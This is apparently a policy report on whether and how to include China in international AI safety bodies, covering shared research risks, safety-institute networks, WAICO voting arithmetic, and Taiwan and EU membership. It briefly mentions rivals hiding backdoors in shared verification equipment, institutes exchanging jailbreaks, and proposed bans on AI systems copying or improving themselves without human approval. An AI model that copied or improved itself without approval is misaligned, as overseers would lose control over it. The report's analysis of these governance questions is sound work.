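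Access to a model can mean anything from typing questions into it to examining its weights. Sharing access would probably be a lopsided exchange. Many of the best Chinese models are already open-weight, so a rule that gave every member equal access would require American companies to give up more than Chinese companies. A Chinese tester with the weights of an American model could also use them for far more than testing.

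There is a Cold War precedent for sharing security practices with a rival. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. The United States could similarly share general advice on protecting model weights, since Americans would be in danger if criminals stole a powerful Chinese model. Details of a particular laboratory's security, however, would mainly help thieves.

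### Which safety research suits rivals

Bucknall and colleagues examined these risks for four areas of technical research. They asked whether cooperation in each area might:

- advance what the most capable AI systems anywhere can do
- help a rival to catch up or move ahead
- expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in computer networks that a state relies on
- give a rival a chance to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor, or secret way in, in shared software

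They rated every combination on a scale that in practice ran from minimal to moderate.

| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
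| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all sides already know.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Rivals can do this fairly safely because they can decide beforehand which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. But a rival that helped design the checking equipment might hide a backdoor in it and later fake its own compliance. Publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would make this harder.

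Evaluations, which test a model's abilities and safety, carry more risk because those for hacking or weapons need specialist knowledge. Sharing infrastructure, meaning the tools and computers that researchers use, is also risky because a computing cluster shared for safety research could be used to train a harmful model. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, but they do not advise against cooperation on the other two.

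The risk varies a good deal within each of these broad categories. Evaluations, for example, include tests for cyber-attacks but also tests for biased answers, which reveal little of military value. Thurnherr lists testing software among the things to share by default. The apparent conflict with the poor rating for infrastructure is mostly one of labels, since Bucknall and colleagues also think that general testing platforms such as Britain's *Inspect* carry little risk of exposing secrets. Thurnherr is one of the later paper's 22 authors, so the agreement between the two is not independent support.

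A bigger weakness is that the ratings cover risks but not benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge and leave for later work. Protocols, for example, are safe to discuss largely because they contain little that is new. A government that chose projects from the table alone would pick the safest topics and might never get to the research that could prevent a disaster.

The favourable rating for verification also applies to research on verification methods, but using those methods is riskier. Bucknall and colleagues accept that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems. China would have particular reason to worry because a count of its advanced chips could help the United States enforce its export controls. None of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese researchers might have rated that risk higher.

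### The network of safety institutes

The most relevant existing body is the network of AI safety institutes, founded by governments that mostly trusted one another. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

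The members agreed to work together on research, testing, the interpretation of test results and wider participation in safety science. They also presented their first joint test, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). The test examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts. None of this was secret, and Meta had already published the model's weights. The test was still useful because it showed that small differences in method could affect the results.

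China has been absent from the network since it began. This may be partly because it had no equivalent institute in November 2024, but its own association appeared three months later. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network's purpose has changed more than its membership. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing and stressed that public trust would help people adopt AI. The network's 2024 mission had put more weight on reducing harm.

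The members then published a list of points they agreed on, including that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, report the uncertainty in its results and consider different languages and cultures. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had not settled what evaluators should share and what they should keep back.

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can mark. It explains how to choose a test, measure a model's abilities fairly and check the results for errors. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model gives people real help with a task.

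The security objection applies mainly to what the institutes tell one another privately, since anyone in Beijing can read the guide and the network's other published work. At the launch the institutes promised to share results from their own countries "as appropriate", and the Canadian post treats members as suitable recipients of jailbreaks. Admitting China to these private exchanges would be a much larger step than inviting Chinese scientists to help write the next guide.

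China's absence also disadvantages the members. Chinese testers would be well placed to find safeguards that fail in Chinese. If Chinese institutes use different methods, a British official can't easily tell what it means when they declare a model safe. Even friendly institutes working on the same model had this difficulty in the first joint test.

The network plans to pay particular attention to AI agents in its next guidance, which will make it harder to decide what to share with a rival. Better tests of agents would be valuable to everyone after the intrusions of 2026, but instructions for testing how well an agent can hack would be much more useful to an attacker than advice on statistics. Six of the ten members, including Britain and the United States, signed a declaration in November 2026 on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reports that the signatories will work together against the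 theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, including the knowledge needed to produce it. The declaration would make a Chinese seat in closed meetings awkward to defend, although it does not forbid voluntary exchanges.

### China's counterpart

China presented its version of a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted it as a bid for inclusion after the network had left China out. The Chinese name, which literally means a research network for AI development and safety, puts development first.

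The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and Chinese-language documents. It found that the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. The association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do, although some of its member organisations run tests. Those tests cover both outputs that might damage China's image and dangers such as advice on making harmful chemicals. Their quality is sometimes unclear.

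The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Its leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship.

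This structure need not disqualify the association from the network, since Canada and France also built their institutes from existing organisations. But it makes it harder to know who would receive confidential information. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also provides services to the military industry. A jailbreak sent to the association might stay with a few safety researchers at Tsinghua or spread further. A foreign institute would want to know who could read it and what Chinese law could require them to pass on.

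The two sides have met at public events. The association held an official side event at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 (Institute for AI International Governance, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event*, 2025). It had another chance to meet foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Joint testing would go well beyond these contacts, because the two sides would have to agree on a model, a method and what to publish.

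Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese policy, predicts that the new world AI organisation will replace the association as China's main body for AI safety governance. That is plausible for diplomacy, but an organisation of dozens of states is less suited to representing Chinese laboratories in a technical exchange with the British institute. The association or one of its members may still be needed for that.

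### What scientists can do that officials cannot

Scientists from both sides also meet without representing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Western and Chinese researchers together since 2023, including Bengio and Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed limits for all AI systems, such as a ban on copying or improving themselves without human approval. At a later meeting in Venice they discussed research on verification, and Bucknall and colleagues cite that discussion as one reason to consider such research.

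The Singapore Consensus came from a larger meeting in April 2025, where about a hundred researchers, including some from the United States and China, worked on shared priorities for safety research. They grouped the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The Beijing statement proposed limits on what AI systems should do, whereas the Singapore Consensus mainly listed research that could make such limits workable. It therefore required less of governments, and participants could start the research without a treaty.

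An American official who endorsed the Beijing limits would be making policy, and other governments would ask how the United States planned to act on them. A professor can endorse them in a personal capacity and change her mind a year later. Scientists can also discuss a danger before their governments agree that it exists. They usually know fewer secrets than an official with access to classified tests, although a researcher from a frontier company may know a great deal.

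Scientists' conversations can still reach governments. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by attending the Bletchley summit and joining international statements. Chinese academics often carry ideas to senior leaders, and several who attended such meetings later gained a formal platform in CnAISDA. Some of the experts Singer and colleagues describe had promoted CnAISDA themselves, so their accounts may exaggerate its influence.

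The same closeness to government blurs the division between scientists and officials. A Chinese academic may have little freedom to criticise her government in public, and a Western participant may wonder who will read the notes she takes. Scientists also cannot order a company to open its models or promise that a government will report an accident. Their meetings help show which exchanges might be acceptable, but officials need to approve the exchanges that carry real risk, and institutions need to keep them secure.

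### Joining to obstruct or to gather information

A rival might also join a body with no intention of helping it, and could obstruct it by asking for more studies and better definitions each time the members came close to a rule. Such requests are hard to tell from honest caution because AI testing is immature. Delay would do little harm in the present network, which issues only guidance, but could do serious harm in a body that had to agree on limits before developers released a more dangerous model.

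Some evidence for this worry comes from technical standards, where states and companies have often promoted rules that favour themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies and officials pushed standards through the UN's telecommunications agency, and how China could then apply those standards to foreign companies at home, using world trade rules as justification. They also cite research finding that such misuse by Chinese participants is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. A body on AI safety would probably see some of this behaviour from American companies too.

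Gathering information is harder to prevent, because a member can learn from what others ask as well as from what they reveal. If Western institutes repeatedly asked for better ways to detect one kind of cyber-attack, a Chinese delegate could reasonably guess that they had trouble detecting it. Even if the body withheld its test files, members would reveal some of their concerns in any serious discussion of methods.

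In the same way, the other members could learn which dangers Chinese testers take seriously, how strictly they test and which officials have the authority to act on the results. Outsiders know little about the quality of Chinese safety tests, so Western governments might well learn more than China would from a discussion limited to incidents and general methods. They would lose that advantage if the Chinese delegates only listened, so the members would have reason to share information only in return for something of similar value.

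## Partial membership, staged entry and votes

Governments that worry about what a rival might learn or obstruct have options between full membership and exclusion. They can let the rival attend without a vote, work with it on some subjects only, give it fewer obligations than other members, or start without it and admit it later. Its influence then depends largely on the voting rules.

### Observers

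Observer status requires the least commitment from both sides. The Financial Express' *Bangladesh set to join China-led AI bloc WAICO as observer* reports that Bangladesh would join "initially as an observer". As an observer, its government can see how the organisation works before it owes annual contributions or has to ratify a treaty.

The founders can attach conditions to observer status. The Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with territory in the Arctic, accepted China as an observer in 2013. The Council required applicants to recognise its members' sovereignty in the region, and observers take no part in its decisions. An AI body could also require its observers to report serious accidents.

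But observers usually have few other duties, so the status does little to restrain a state that builds dangerous models. It also does not protect sensitive information, because observers hear whatever members say in front of them. Observer status suits a body that discusses science or standards much better than one that inspects laboratories. A state can also remain an observer for a long time. China became an observer to the WTO's agreement on government procurement in 2002 and applied to join in 2007, but was still negotiating more than fifteen years later.

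### Separate tracks

A body can also divide its work by subject and let states join only some parts. Britain did this in a simple way at Bletchley Park. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) argues for cooperation in specific areas of AI, where governments can build on practical results without first agreeing on broad principles. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO. Such documents can show which subjects governments are willing to discuss, but not whether success in one area leads to agreement in another.

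Separate membership tracks deal with the security objection fairly well. China could exchange incident notices and general test methods with the other members while staying out of a group that shares access to unreleased models. The members would still argue about which information belongs in which track, since a report that an AI agent broke into a foreign network would also show that the agent could be useful as a weapon.

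The main drawback of separate tracks is that they make some bargains harder. China might accept limits on dangerous models in return for advanced chips, but negotiators who handle the two subjects separately have less to trade.

The track on limits might also go ahead without the states it most needs. The WTO's Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which removed tariffs on computers and chips, avoided a similar problem by taking effect only when the participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products. A track on frontier AI could likewise start only when its members hosted 90% of the computing power used for it. Any state with more than a tenth of that computing power would then have to join before the track could start. That would certainly include the United States, and China if its share were large enough.

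### Different duties

Members of the same body can have different duties. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries later deadlines, and the IAEA asked little of the Soviet Union. Different duties bring in states that would refuse the full terms, but they make the rules harder to follow and enforce.

Members can also end up under different rules when only some of them accept an amendment. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) gives the example of Côte d'Ivoire, which was using the amended version of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property while neighbouring Ghana was using the original. If two countries defined an AI accident differently, a company operating in both might have to report an event in only one of them. That would be a nuisance, but two versions of a ban on publishing dangerous weights would be much worse, because people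 everywhere could copy any weights published under the looser version.

Temporary exceptions are easier to defend than permanent ones if the text is clear about what happens when they end. China's terms of entry to the WTO were not clear enough about this, and China and its trading partners still disagreed after 2016 about how to treat Chinese prices.

### Starting small

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that a body that starts with the states keenest to cooperate, and admits others in order of keenness, can reach deeper cooperation at each stage than one that includes every state from the start. Staged entry eases the trade-off between breadth and depth but does not remove it.

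The earlier example of eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, can illustrate how this might work. Suppose the five keenest found the body and choose a limit by simple majority, so that the third state's preference wins. The other six then join one by one. What happens to the limit depends on how many votes it takes to change it:

- With a simple majority, the members loosen the limit to what the sixth state wants, which is what all eleven would have chosen at the start.
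- With a two-thirds majority, loosening takes eight votes. Exactly eight states want a looser limit than the third state does, so they can still loosen it.
- With a three-quarters majority, loosening takes nine votes. The eight fall one short, and the founders' limit survives.

In this example the founders gain a lasting advantage only if their rules are hard to change. The European Union protects its rules in a similar way by requiring applicants to adopt existing EU law, sometimes with extra time, and giving them little chance to renegotiate it.

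But the eleventh state wants hardly any limit, so it will join only if membership brings some other benefit or its preferences change. Countries that applied to the EU wanted access to its market and often its money. No AI body has anything as valuable to offer China. Staged admission also takes years, and a treaty on frontier AI may need China within months.

Latecomers may resent rules they did not write. China still called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory when it entered the IAEA in 1984, but it joined the treaty in 1992, so resentment does not always keep a country out. Resentment is a bigger problem for an AI body that wants outsiders to accept its right to make rules, because a government can fairly complain that it had no part in rules that bind it. The founders could promise to review the rules after a few years with every member taking part, but they would then lose some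 of the protection that made it attractive to start small.

New members can also obstruct old ones, especially if decisions require consensus. BRICS grew from five members to ten, plus ten "partners" (Dória and de Carvalho, *Life After Expansion*, 2025). At the 2025 Rio summit, Egypt and Ethiopia, which had joined the year before, blocked BRICS from endorsing South Africa's bid for a seat on the UN Security Council, according to Chatham House's *The Rio summit showed that BRICS is less anti-Western* (2025). *Life After Expansion* describes how Brazil, as chair that year, coped with the larger membership by narrowing the agenda, choosing inclusive wording and taking decisions in phases. These methods make it easier to agree on a text, though inclusive wording is often vague.

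### How many states are needed to begin

The founders also have to decide how many ratifications will bring their agreement into force. WAICO needs only three, as Magliveras points out. The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, needed 60. It had 100 parties by 23 September 2026, about a year after passing that threshold, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). A high threshold evidently doesn't have to keep a treaty small, though marine life is a much less contentious subject than frontier AI.

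A low threshold lets WAICO start early, but its first few members may make decisions that affect every state that ratifies later. The agreement leaves much of the detail to the council, including the financial regulations and the scale of annual contributions. If only China, Russia and one other state were parties at the first meeting, those three could decide all of this. Magliveras also thinks the organisation's future would be in doubt if few others joined.

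The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified. If an AI treaty had the same rule and named both countries, each country would know that it would not be bound unless the other was too, but either could stop the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

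### What the proposals offer outsiders

Proposals for AI bodies differ widely in how they treat non-members. Ho and colleagues rely mostly on inducements, such as access to frontier AI. They also point out that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable regulation, for fear of misuse or theft. A non-member might therefore lose access to some products even if no government set out to punish it.

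*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. A state would pass if its own regulation met international minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal follows the example of aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies already assess how well states enforce common rules.

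Certification is attractive because a state could pass whatever its form of government, as long as it enforced the rules. The import ban looks less practical. Manufacturers increasingly use AI to design and make ordinary goods, so a strict ban on an uncertified China would stop a large part of its trade. Members would be reluctant to impose one, and the certifiers would be under pressure to pass any state whose exports the others needed.

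*Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies take the lead. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to computing power. Unlike existing export controls, this would give a state that wanted chips a reason to accept safety rules. The plan would work only while members dominated the supply of chips, and China is trying to make its own.

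The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and track advanced chips. The parties would try to keep these chips from outsiders and could take protective action against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

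The draft is harsher on outsiders than O'Keefe's plan, but its threats are more credible because the strongest potential holdout would be a member. Smaller countries would have good reason to object that two powers had set limits for them all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The WAICO agreement of 2026, by contrast, has no penalty for staying out. It allows the organisation to earn money from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could even sell services to non-members. A member may leave after giving at least a year's notice. These easy terms suit an organisation that mainly provides training and access, but they would work much less well for one that limited frontier AI, because a member could give notice as soon as a limit became inconvenient.

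### Equal votes, weighted votes and reserved seats

*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) found that treaties typically give each member state one vote. Some also require the state to have an accredited representative present, and a few forbid a representative to vote for more than one state. Equal votes are simple and respect the formal equality of states. But they let many countries without frontier developers impose rules on the two countries that have most of those developers, and these two would probably ignore the rules or stay out.

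Some bodies therefore give more votes to states that contribute more. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. The weights can also change. When governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, the American participant held 61% of the shares that determined its votes. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any one participant's voting share at 40%.

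It is hard to find a fair way to weight votes in an international AI body. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could pass anything alone under a two-thirds rule, because it has about three quarters of the capacity in the largest known clusters. If they were weighted by population and every country were a member, India and China could together block anything under the same rule, because slightly more than a third of the world's people live there.

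Another solution is to give every member a vote in a general assembly but leave most decisions to a smaller board with reserved seats. The board of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has separate groups of seats for states important in air transport, states that provide the most facilities for air navigation, and regions that would otherwise lack representation.

Changing the size of such a board can be slow. In October 2016, governments signed a protocol to enlarge ICAO's board, the Council, from 36 members to 40. According to ICAO (2024), the protocol received its hundredth ratification only in August 2024, and the change was still not in force. An AI body would do better to reserve seats by formula than to name the countries that hold them. The IAEA's statute does this by giving seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, which is how China got one soon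 after it joined.

A body can also require two majorities at once. Since 1990, the Montreal Protocol has required two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, for certain decisions on which the parties cannot reach consensus. An AI body could require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only the United States and China were in the first group, however, each would have a veto, because a majority of two states requires both.

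Requiring consensus reassures states that fear being outvoted, but it also lets any one member block a decision. The usual compromise is to try for consensus and vote if that fails. The minority then has a reason to bargain, because the majority can eventually go ahead without it.

### Counting votes in WAICO

WAICO has adopted this compromise. If every effort to reach consensus in its council fails, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, with one vote each. The quorum is two thirds of all members.

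The table applies these rules to memberships of different sizes. It assumes that every state present votes for or against.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if all members vote | Votes needed if only a quorum votes | Votes that can block if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the fewest possible at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29, the states that signed on 16 July 2026 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
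| 38, all the signatories | 26 | 26 | 18 | 13 |
| 69, after 31 Western and allied states join | 46 | 46 | 31 | 24 |

Magliveras calculates that with 29 members and a quorum of 20, 13 votes could carry a decision. It would actually take 14, because two thirds of 20 is 13.3. He also warns that if there were only three members, one state could decide alone. That could happen only if every other state present abstained, since international bodies do not usually count an abstaining state as voting.

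With 38 members, 26 votes are enough to pass any decision, and 18 can be enough if attendance is low. China therefore could not pass a proposal alone, and could block one only if at least twelve other members voted with it. In practice it has more influence than its one vote gives it, because it hosts the secretariat and many members hope for its help.

If the 27 EU countries, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan all joined, the organisation would have 69 members. A decision would need 46 votes if every member voted. The 38 founders would be eight votes short even if they all agreed. The 31 newcomers could block a decision even if seven of them sided with the founders, but they would need the support of at least 15 founders to pass one.

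The newcomers could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the founders alone would not make a quorum. If all 31 newcomers but only 15 founders came to a meeting, the newcomers could outvote the founders.

The founders would lose the power to decide alone well before all 31 had joined. With 19 newcomers there would be 57 members, and the founders' 38 votes would be exactly two thirds. The twentieth newcomer would leave them one vote short of that share. The founders could keep their two-thirds majority by slowing admissions, because the council approves applications and the agreement sets no criteria for them. If the ordinary voting rule applies to admission, 13 of the 38 founders could block an applicant.

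This count treats the founders and the newcomers as two blocs, which they are not. Brazil and Kenya might often agree with France on safety rules, and Hungary might agree with China. The count is most useful for showing that Western countries could have some influence over a China-led organisation. By joining in large numbers, they could block rules they disliked, although they could not make it adopt rules that China and most of the other founders opposed.

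### Taiwan

Most international bodies admit only states, which shuts out Taiwan despite its importance to the supply of chips. Trade bodies have admitted it by defining members differently. The WTO admits any separate customs territory that controls its own external trade, so Taiwan could join in January 2002, three weeks after China. Its full name there is the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, usually shortened to Chinese Taipei. It also sits as Chinese Taipei in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), whose members call themselves economies instead of states.

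An AI body could do the same by admitting any jurisdiction that regulates its own chipmakers and AI developers. The regional group that applies the rules against money laundering in Asia and the Pacific is a closer precedent for AI regulation than the WTO. It has included Chinese Taipei since it was founded in 1997, which let it check what Taiwan's banks were doing without anyone having to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

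If China were a member, it would have to agree to Taiwan's participation, and it has become less willing to do so. It accepted Taiwan as an observer at the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016, when the government in Taipei was friendlier to Beijing. The invitations stopped after a less friendly party took office. Taiwan's place in the WTO has lasted because membership does not depend on a new invitation each year. The founders of an AI body would therefore be wise to settle Taiwan's status in the founding agreement, though this might be the hardest clause to negotiate.

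If China refused, the body could deal with the chipmakers instead. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), could report its sales of advanced chips under contracts with its customers, and the United States and the Netherlands could add conditions to the equipment they supply. This might be enough to track chips, but it would leave the Taiwanese government without a say in rules affecting its most important industry.

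### The European Union

The EU is not a state either, but its member countries have given it wide powers over trade and technology. It can join treaties that allow it to, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) set out its entry to the Council of Europe's AI convention. Magliveras expects that the EU will never be interested in WAICO because it has its own AI Act. That conclusion seems hasty, since the Act did not stop the EU from signing the convention.

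Treaties that admit regional organisations need a rule to stop an organisation and its member countries from both voting. The European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025), a paper for negotiators on another treaty, collects examples of such rules. Under the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, a regional organisation casts as many votes as it has member countries that are parties, but only on matters within its powers. It may not vote if any of those countries casts its own vote.

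The choice of rule would matter greatly in WAICO, whose agreement is open to states. If the agreement were changed to let the EU join in place of its members, with a single vote, the 31 newcomers would become five. A decision would then need 29 of 43 votes, and the founders could still pass anything alone. The EU would have more influence if its 27 countries joined individually and voted together.

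### AI companies

Frontier developers know more about their models than any government does, so a body that kept them out would be poorly informed. Ho and colleagues suggest that a governance organisation could include companies and civil society as well as states, and might work with industry groups to check compliance. They also describe a partnership of governments and companies to spread access to AI, like the partnerships that distribute vaccines.

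The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits participants other than states, including companies and regional organisations, as Sector Members. BSS's *BIMSTEC joins ITU development sector as member* (2026) reports that the union admitted BIMSTEC, a group of countries around the Bay of Bengal, as a Sector Member. Sector Members take part in technical work, but only states vote in the union's supreme conference.

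Each country in the International Labour Organization sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and all four can vote separately. A similar arrangement for AI would give companies votes on limits to their own products. The labour body balances employers with workers, whose interests are often opposed, but it is less clear who should balance OpenAI or DeepSeek. Consumer groups and independent scientists could in principle, but they have far less money and usually no access to unreleased models.

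Companies can also gain influence without a seat, through donations. Company donations to WAICO must not distort its purposes, but Sytnik points out that the agreement requires neither a public register of donations nor a specific procedure for conflicts of interest. A company with a technical seat, no vote and a duty to disclose its payments would probably be less of a problem than a large donor with no formal role.

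Companies may sometimes take part when their governments will not. Zhipu AI joined the company commitments at Seoul, while China did not join the ministers' statement. But a company cannot promise foreign inspectors access to its laboratories, because its government can keep them out.

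## When rival bodies compete for the same states

A government that dislikes a body's terms or cannot join it can found another one. Western governments have set up AI groups without China, and China has founded WAICO. Each side now wants some of the same countries as members.

### Why states found rival bodies

In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) study what happens when states use one international institution to challenge another. They set three conditions for such cases. An institution with its own rules must already exist in the field. A dissatisfied coalition, which may include outsiders, must move its activity to a different institution. The second institution's rules or practices must conflict with those of the first or significantly change them.

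The process usually begins when the coalition fails to change the existing institution from within. If the coalition has no alternative, little happens. If it has one and can credibly threaten to use it, the existing institution will normally adapt to avoid losing authority. A rival is likely to emerge when nobody believes the threat, or when a member or the institution's own staff can block the change.

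A rival body can end up sharing most of its members with the body it was set up to challenge. Germany thought the International Energy Agency paid too much attention to fossil fuels, so in 2009 it led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency. The United States and the older agency's staff resisted. Seventy-five states signed at the start, and four years later there were well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the older agency's other members. Morse and Keohane add that the older agency seems to have become more positive about renewable energy in response.

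Powerful states also set up new groups when existing rules don't suit them. In 2002 Spanish and American officials found missiles on a North Korean ship but had to release the ship because they had no legal basis for seizing the cargo. The United States could not easily change the law of the sea, so it started an informal group with ten partners to make such searches easier. More than 100 states eventually took part, but China, India, Brazil and South Africa did not.

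WAICO meets the first two conditions fairly well. China was outside most of the Western AI groups and had the money and technology to offer an alternative. But WAICO has not yet issued rules on building or testing models, so the safety institutes and the OECD have nothing to disagree with. Like the renewable energy agency, it could still end up sharing many members with rival groups, if the governments behind them allow it.

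### One body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask whether the world would be better off with a single AI body. They wrote while governments were still negotiating what became the Global Partnership on AI, and drew mostly on the history of trade and environmental agreements.

A single body has more authority than several and is less likely to contradict itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. Having many bodies also costs more, since each needs experts and holds meetings. Poor countries and small charities have to choose which bodies to send delegates to, while rich countries can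 send them to all.

A single body is slow to set up and hard to repair. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered services, farming and intellectual property. Still, AI is changing so fast that even a few extra years of negotiation would matter. If a single body then failed, or fell under the influence of one government or industry, there might be no other body ready to do its work.

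When several bodies cover the same issue, governments can go "forum shopping", taking it wherever they expect the best result. In the 1980s, developing countries were blocking stricter patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each state had one vote. The United States and other rich countries moved the issue to trade talks and got their rules there, because countries that refused them would have lost the benefits of the whole trade agreement. Cihon and colleagues note that weaker states can also forum shop, but that the United States led most of the successful examples.

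They conclude that a well-designed central body could be best, but that a badly designed one might be worse than having many. In the meantime they recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they deal with problems that nobody else covers. In late 2026 the bodies conflicted more over membership than over rules. The largest gap was that none of them limited the development of frontier models. A single body would probably have left the same gap, because it would have needed the same governments to agree.

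States can forum-shop only if they can use more than one forum. If the sponsor of one body makes its members leave another, small states lose much of the benefit of having a choice.

### What the main parties want

The United States wants other countries to use American AI and opposes international control of AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed exporting American chips, models, software and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals, and called for action against Chinese influence in international bodies. Two months later, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

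Since September 2026 the Trump administration has been more willing to discuss AI's dangers with Beijing, but no more willing to accept global rules. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. In the same speech, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes at length, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump could discuss dangers with Beijing while opposing global regulation because a deal between two governments leaves each free to withdraw.

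China wants a larger say in AI governance and an end to the restrictions on its access to technology. Its 2023 initiative opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut off supplies, called for developing countries to have a greater voice, and supported talks at the UN on an international AI institution. Its 2025 action plan was more practical, with thirteen points that covered infrastructure, data, energy, open-source development and training as well as safety.

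Beijing followed the WAICO signing with a position paper a week later, on 23 July 2026. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes the paper as built around "digital sovereignty", each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. The idea appeals to governments that dislike foreign lectures on surveillance and to those that don't want to depend on American companies.

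According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminars over five years, and centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union. The places come to about a thousand a year for more than a hundred countries, enough to train some officials and engineers in each but not a national workforce. Sytnik reports that China offered 30 countries an early-warning system for dangerous weather.

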